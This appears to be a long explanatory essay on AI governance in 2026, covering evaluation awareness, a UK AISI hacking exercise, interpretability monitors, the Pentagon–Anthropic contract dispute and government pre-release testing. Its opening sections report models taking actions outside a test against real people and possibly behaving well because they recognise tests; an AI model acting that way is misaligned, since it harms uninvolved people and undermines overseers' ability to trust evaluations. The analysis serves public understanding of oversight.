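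cheema's complaint is that Anthropic measures how often its models suspect a test but offers almost no estimate of how much this changes what they do. Some arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves at some unknown rate when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 43 per cent of the time and the measured rate of misbehaviour is 3.1 per cent, the unknown rate is 3.1 divided by 0.57, or about 5 per cent. If it suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, the unknown rate is 3.1 divided by 0.04, or more than 77 per cent. These percentages come from different tests, and considering that something may be a test is a long way from acting on it, so neither answer is an estimate for Mythos 5.2. But the same reassuring result is compatible with a model that rarely misbehaves and with one that usually does, until somebody measures the effect of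 the suspicion.

In the summer of 2026 the UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better when the two organisations investigated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Either would produce the same good behaviour in a test, so repeating the test will not show which explanation is right.

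The incident also weakens the criticism that AI misbehaves only in scenarios researchers invent. It happened during an ordinary test of ability, with no affair or deadline written into the exercise, and it harmed people who had no part in the test.

When a model identifies a situation as a possible test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety, but its misbehaviour is still informative. Tests therefore support pessimists more easily than optimists. Even so, Zvi Mowshowitz, who is usually quick to criticise the laboratories, agreed "tentatively" with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5.2 was low. He disputed the company's judgement on a separate risk, the automation of AI research.

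### Looking inside the model

Behaviour in tests may be an unreliable guide, so researchers would like to see what a model is computing. This is the aim of interpretability. Roeland Decorte asked for something similar at CogX when he told people who fear AI to invest in systems that others can inspect. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words. The activations contain information that never appears in the answer, but nobody designed them for people to read.

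For years Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to break models down into understandable parts and work out how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team had largely turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, away from what Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, call "ambitious reverse-engineering". Two of the field's leading groups have therefore set aside fully explaining a neural network as a near-term goal. This is a setback for anyone who hoped that understanding would come before superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly cite it.

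Efforts to understand models partially are going better. In May 2026 Anthropic published a way of turning activations, the numbers a model computes internally, into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. If the rebuilt numbers closely match the originals, the description must have contained most of what mattered. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as an advance on the team's earlier tools, whose output was hard to interpret.

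Even a good reconstruction does not guarantee that every sentence in the description is true. A phrase may help the second model rebuild the numbers but mislead a person. Dubach notes that decoded text can contain false claims and varies with the part of the network that researchers examine. A single alarming sentence is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove what the model was planning.

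Lindsey describes two practical uses for such tools. One is to work out why a model acted as it did in an incident, by changing the context, rerunning the situation and looking for the parts of the network involved. Anthropic used interpretability this way to investigate the 2026 break-ins. This suits the laboratory researchers' approach, because they are more likely to remove a fault if they know its cause than if they train against the symptom.

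The other approach is to watch models while they work. Newer models are harder to monitor by reading what they write, so Anthropic now also runs monitors based on the models' internal activity. These can catch problems that other checks miss, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor would still find an imperfect alarm useful, because they never expected one safeguard to do everything and would combine it with restricted access and human approval. Bengio and Hinton could accept it as one of the safeguards they want, but doubt that it is enough for much stronger systems. It helps least with the strict version of Russell's red lines, which requires a developer to show before release that a system will never cross one. An alarm can warn that a model may be about to do something forbidden, but the absence of a warning does not prove that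 the model never will.

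## 2026: the Pentagon and Anthropic dispute who limits military AI

Researchers who test AI models want time to learn what a model will do before anyone relies on it. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, ordered his department to put the newest models into military use within 30 days of their public release. The order is in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

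Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force, one that redesigns its work around AI instead of adding AI to old routines. He set up seven projects to lead this change and gave each six months to produce a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where he wants "blockers" removed.

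Writers who argued about racing in 2024 and 2025 disagreed over whether anyone could avoid it, but Hegseth takes the race as given. He writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he estimates neither risk and names no rival country in the unclassified text. He also doesn't define alignment, so "imperfect alignment" could mean AI that pursues the wrong aims, or only offices that haven't agreed on a plan. If he meant AI, he made it official policy to trade safety for speed, which Armstrong and colleagues had warned competitors might do. David van Weel of NATO had asked at CogX for rules that officials could keep up to date, whereas Hegseth wants to keep the models up to date and remove rules that get in their way.

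The memorandum also gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. This conflicted with Anthropic's contract terms, which ruled out some uses that might be lawful.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already a trusted supplier before the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

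Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which usually means weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving the strike. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction, and the company gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

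Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained the company's objections to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible "that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A more reliable model would weaken the case against autonomous weapons, but it would also make mass surveillance more effective and therefore more worrying to Anthropic.

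Both limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic relied on the department to keep to them. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model once the department has it. Its leverage was that it could decline to supply the next model, and Hegseth's 30-day rule made the department need new models more often.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile,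 since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban covered even contractors' use of Claude for work unrelated to the military, such as payroll.

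Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Anthropic feared that the penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

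### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company challenged him in both the federal court in California and the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| Date in 2026 | California court (2010 law, and the wider bans) | D.C. Circuit (2018 law) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Blocks the penalties for the time being | |
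| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the label |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the label, 2–1 |

In April the D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI during a war, as MeriTalk reported. The California court was much harder on the government. It found that officials had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public. It also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the 2010 law, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system, and that the law does not let the secretary ban contractors from unrelated business with a company.

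After the August ruling, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The label under the 2018 law remained in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it four weeks later. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's view that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

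The two courts therefore disagree about the motive, and the record gives each some support. In his memorandum justifying the label, Michael complained that Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which fits the finding of retaliation. But Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract and came two days before Amodei's public statement, although it followed weeks of press coverage and an essay by Amodei about AI abuses in democracies. The breadth of the penalties is better evidence of a wish to punish. If the department only wanted a supplier without conditions, it could have ended the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

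Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

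### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote Amodei out. Commanders also need to know before a battle what their equipment will be allowed to do. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. Such a call would probably be impractical during a missile attack. More suppliers would make this worse, since an army that bought from eight companies might have to follow eight sets of private rules for war. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

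However, "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds where the law barely covers AI. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely. Most of the people who decide whether a secret use is lawful also work for the government that wants it.

Anthropic's best argument is that it trained and tested Claude, so it has reason to know where Claude fails. An engineer who refuses to certify a bridge for tanks is not interfering with military strategy. Refusing to sell also takes nothing from the army that it already had. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals judges in May that the government can choose not to buy the model if it finds it unsuitable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

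Suppose a targeting model recommends 1,000 strikes and has a tested error rate of 2 per cent, so 20 of the strikes would hit civilians. If an officer reviews every recommendation and catches three-quarters of the errors, five wrong strikes remain. Without the review, all 20 go ahead, but the army fires sooner. Whether the speed is worth 15 more wrong strikes depends on the threat, the laws of war and what happens to soldiers who wait. A software company has no special knowledge of these things, so the government has the better claim to decide.

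The error rate holds only for conditions like those in the tests. If snow or camouflage raises it to 10 per cent, the unreviewed system makes 100 wrong strikes. The developer may suspect this first, because it knows what the model was trained on, but the army may be the first to see it happen, in classified operations that Anthropic cannot watch. Each needs what the other knows, which is a good reason to make both disclose errors but a weaker reason to give the developer a veto. A developer that still thinks the system is too dangerous can decline to sell it for that purpose.

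Knowing a system's error rates does little to justify Anthropic's other refusal, which concerns surveillance. The company would object more to a flawless system than to a clumsy one, so its objection is political. Its engineers have no special authority on politics, though they may still decline to take part. The California court agreed that the department is free to choose its suppliers. If each side may refuse to work with the other, the remaining dispute is over how far a government may punish a company for refusing.

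### Who gives the orders, and whether anyone does

In this dispute, both sides mostly assume that Claude will follow orders, and they disagree about who may give them. People who fear losing control of AI worry instead that a system will obey no one. A perfectly obedient system would make this dispute more serious, because whoever controlled it could watch a whole population without needing thousands of willing officials.

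Autonomous weapons raise both problems. The contract that Hegseth wanted would give a commander every legal right over a weapon, but it could not prevent the weapon from misinterpreting a street scene. In Stix and colleagues' terms, a single mistaken strike might count as a deviation, although the harm is irreversible for the people it kills. The same fault in thousands of identical drones could do much more harm.

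The dispute also concerns what nobody can see inside a model. Michael warned in his memorandum that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or backdoors. The California court found that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box AI. Its remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgements into a model before delivery.

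That is possible in principle, but a buyer who tests a model from outside would struggle to tell whether its maker sabotaged it or it picked up a bad aim by accident. Either kind of model might behave well in every test and fail in a war. Anthropic's tools for looking inside a model are imperfect and could hardly settle the question for the Pentagon. The department's most serious technical objection to Claude therefore also applies to the models that replaced it. The government said the difference was "trust" in the supplier, but that does not protect against accidents.

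### The replacements

Other developers accepted the department's terms. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists the eight companies that agreed in May to put AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI had announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater".

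This is the race dynamic among suppliers, in which a company that holds out loses the business to a competitor with fewer objections. Anthropic's refusal may have kept Claude out of uses the company considered dangerous, but it could not stop the military from trying those uses with another model.

The companies' staff and trade groups were less compliant. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations filed another. One of them, CCIA, later objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

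The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude after the government banned it. The 180 days allowed for removal ran out on 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Claude and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) says the removal ran late because Claude was part of so many systems. In early October the BBC learned that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including in Maven, a system for analysing intelligence data (reported in Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

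Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because any supplier might fall behind. Having several suppliers also makes the military less dependent on any one company's terms.

### Disagreement among defence officials

Michael said the change had "been great" and that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both had reasons to describe the change favourably. An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less impressed with GenAI.mil, the platform for unclassified work, and warned against overselling it. The official, who pays for Claude at home, reported getting as much done there in 20 minutes as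 in four hours on government systems. But the official also complained that GenAI.mil can't be used to build agents or work inside an email inbox, so this is not a fair comparison of the models.

Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former national security officials. News reports cited by the California court said the National Security Agency, which is part of Hegseth's department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a month after he declared the company a risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, written for the Pentagon's National Defense University, Elise Annett and James Giordano examine the January strategy and argue that the push for AI changes who holds decision-making authority. If they are right, a commander can lose some control to the software and its suppliers even under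 a contract that allows every lawful use.

### What the October Senate bill would require

In October 2026 senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were trying to steal American technology, while Gillibrand warned that the Pentagon was deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Their bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions.

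The companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights and training, and any theft or sabotage. They would also have to report when a model had evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. Every 90 days they would have to certify that their information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious weakness or worrying behaviour in a model.

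The seven days begin only when the company discovers that the problem is "material", so the company could be slow or lenient in judging it. The Pentagon would still learn of failures that a company might otherwise keep to itself, and the bill covers misbehaviour that California's SB 53 may leave unreported until it causes harm. The bill would also apply to whichever large suppliers the department chose, which fits the evidence better than singling out one company's opaque model as dangerous.

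The duties that Vincent describes would not settle the quarrel that began with Hegseth's memorandum, because they neither limit what the military may do with a model nor protect a company that refuses a use. A developer would also have to tell the Pentagon if its model had bypassed a safeguard, while the Pentagon would have no duty to report back if the model had picked the wrong target.

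## June to November 2026: security agencies begin testing models before release

Pete Hegseth's January order gave the Pentagon 30 days to start using a new model after its release. In June the White House asked AI companies to let security agencies examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release, mainly because models were getting better at hacking. A model that writes good software also tends to be good at finding mistakes in other people's software, and in the spring models began to take over whole simulated company networks without help.

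### What British testers measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test to measure how well models hack. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. In a cyber range, it has to plan and carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

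Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network was small and poorly defended, nobody was trying to stop the model, and it was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

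In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had by then completed The Last Ones too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't easily improve a model's programming without also improving its hacking.

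AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the first rate the length nearly triples in a year, and at the second it grows nearly sixfold. The spring models then exceeded the projections again.

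AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI spent five months on it and expected it to remain difficult for some time. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run was about $168.

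Even a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and no security team was watching. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. The results provide little evidence about whether a model could stay hidden on a live network, but much better evidence that it can get through a fairly secure one on its own.

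Real attacks have grown more slowly than test scores. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). By late September software makers had issued security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said the attackers had not used any new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agencies were right about the direction of change, but so far AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

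### Senator Warner's account of the NSA test

The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, had tried Mythos on secret government systems. On 11 June Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Joshua Rudd, the agency's head, had told him that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* takes Warner's words from The Economist.

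The remark soon circulated online as news that an AI had hacked the NSA, a claim that Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* set out to correct. No government agency has publicly confirmed even Warner's version, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that American officials described a controlled exercise in which Mythos found flaws quickly but did not exploit them to gain access. News outlets disagree about whether the systems belonged to the NSA or to the government more widely.

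Warner's account is second-hand and leaves out how many systems the NSA tested and what access Mythos had at the start. It is decent evidence that the head of the NSA took the model very seriously, but AISI's results are a better guide to what such models can do. The viral version also left out Warner's political point. In the fuller quotation given by Virtual Uncle, a personal blog, Warner thanked God that the developer was Anthropic and warned against relying on a less ethical chief executive and "plain voluntary testing alone".

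### The June order, step by step

Nine days earlier, Donald Trump had signed an order that relied on voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic already let the Commerce Department's standards institute test major models before and after release under earlier agreements, and in May more companies agreed to pre-release tests. Officials were not blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

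Spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models (Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, 2026). Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted both involved. He was thinking of models that could be used for both hacking and defence (Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). Trump withdrew one version of the executive order over fears that it would make America less competitive. Under the draft, the government would have asked for access up to 90 days before release. The final order cut this to 30 days after companies objected that reviews would delay their products (EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*).

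The official text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this process:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of how well AI models hack, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether a model still under development will count. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
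4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as power grids before attackers get similar tools.

The 30 days therefore end when the first partners receive the model, which could be well before the public does. The order also says its testing section does not authorise any mandatory licence. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

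In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can decline the program but not the label. The NSA decides which models to label, using a secret test that the developer cannot contest.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other weaknesses. Major developers might refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. It also describes a shift from AI safety, which includes giving models human values, towards protection from threats such as cyberattacks. The NSA's test measures how well a model hacks when someone tells it to. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio worry more about whether a model obeys an order to stop, which the test would not reveal.

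### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it was modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests. Claude Fable 5 was the public version. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw both. The company restored them on 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

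The Brennan Center (2026) calls the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans also lost access to the model, probably because an online service cannot easily sort its users by nationality. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were less frightened of the model than angry with Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. That explanation is less convincing because the administration also put pressure on OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. On 26 June, two weeks after officials acted against Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that, as a result, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)). Officials therefore probably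 did worry about hacking, though the feud may still explain why they compelled Anthropic but only asked OpenAI.

OpenAI said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default" but thought it was the best route to wider access. It released GPT-5.6 to the public in July.

### Does this amount to licensing?

A licensing rule forbids a company to release a model without the government's permission. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly says the June order really set up an involuntary system of prior approval.

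By the strict definition they are wrong, because no rule required permission. Anthropic released its models without permission and could no longer offer them afterwards. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing law to base it on or a new one from Congress, and the order cites no such law. But export controls rest on an existing law, and the Commerce Department showed that it could use them to take a model off the market within days.

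This gives other companies a reason to consult the government before a release. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. If a voluntary review would delay a release by five days and reliably prevent a similar ban, it is worth accepting whenever the chance of a ban is more than 5 in 19, or about 26 per cent. If the review would take the full 30 days, the delay would be longer than even a certain 19-day ban, so a company would volunteer only if it feared a longer ban or some other punishment. The order also does not promise that taking part will spare a company from export controls.

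For a large developer that expects more bans, the arrangement therefore works much like a licence. But it lacks the features that make licences tolerable in other industries, such as a published standard, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls it a "shadow AI policy", made through separate interventions in individual companies. Two interventions in one month are little evidence of a lasting system.

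### The NSA asks for everything

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cautions that "access" could mean several things, such as using a company's online service, running a version of a model on government systems or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased system.

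The NSA is well qualified to judge how well a model can hack, but it also carries out hacking itself. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, it has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If a model under test finds a flaw in software that both America and China use, the agency's defenders will want it fixed, while its spies may want it kept secret. The June order created a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes. The Treasury leads it, which gives defenders an advocate outside the NSA, although the NSA also helps to run it.

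In August the White House told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models. *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants American open-weight models to be popular all over the world. Excluding these models leaves a serious gap. The government could force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 because Anthropic ran it, but nobody can withdraw published weights, so a test before release is the last chance to act. In November the NCSC blamed the rise in attacks on hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

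The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). In June Senator Ted Budd had written about reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had orders to stop publishing its results (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

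Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could train their models to do well on a published test, and attackers could learn from its details. But AISI publishes the scores, costs and limits of its tests without giving away the solutions. It even published an account of its July hacking exercise, in which agents went after real targets in 10 of 122 runs across several models (Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). American developers can learn more about the hazards of testing from the British government than from the framework their own government wants them to join. The exception is voluntary guidance that the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA released in October, which recommends independent testing and explains how to secure the environments where companies test their models (CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend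 cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026)).

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Three weeks earlier he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The appointment gave the intelligence agencies even more influence over AI policy. A task force cannot give itself the power to block a model, so the administration would still need export controls or some other law to do that.

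### Four ways to organise testing

Two alternatives to the American framework became public in October. Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress, and Anthropic announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company. OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November. The table compares these with the framework and with a licensing law of the kind Russell recommended to the Senate in 2023.

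| Design | Who tests | Who can block a release | On what proof | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American framework | The NSA and other agencies | Nobody under the order, but the Commerce Department used export controls in June | No published standard | Very little |
| Licensing law | A regulator, or testers it approves | The regulator | The developer shows that the model is safe enough | Whatever the law requires |
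| Anthropic's bill | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | A court, if the government asks | The government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Normally at least the court's decision |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside researchers working in the company | Only the company | None that binds the company | The evaluators' reports, with some redactions |

The administration defends its framework as a way to improve security without slowing companies down. The main objection is that officials can act against a company without telling anyone what standard they applied.

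A licensing law appeals to people who, like Russell, think a developer should have to show that a model is safe before exposing everyone to the risk. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns of regulatory capture, arguing that licensing is likely to become a "competitive moat" for established companies. That concern is fair, but a law could exempt small developers, as California's SB 1047 would have done. The James Madison Institute raises a more troubling objection, that if companies cannot earn anything from a model until the White House approves it, a president can demand favours in return for approval, including control over what the model says.

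The events of June weaken this as an argument against a licensing law in particular, because the administration already had great leverage over Anthropic and OpenAI without one. A law with published criteria and appeals to a court might reduce that leverage, provided Congress also stopped officials from using export controls to get round the law. Otherwise, companies would face both licensing and export controls, instead of export controls alone.

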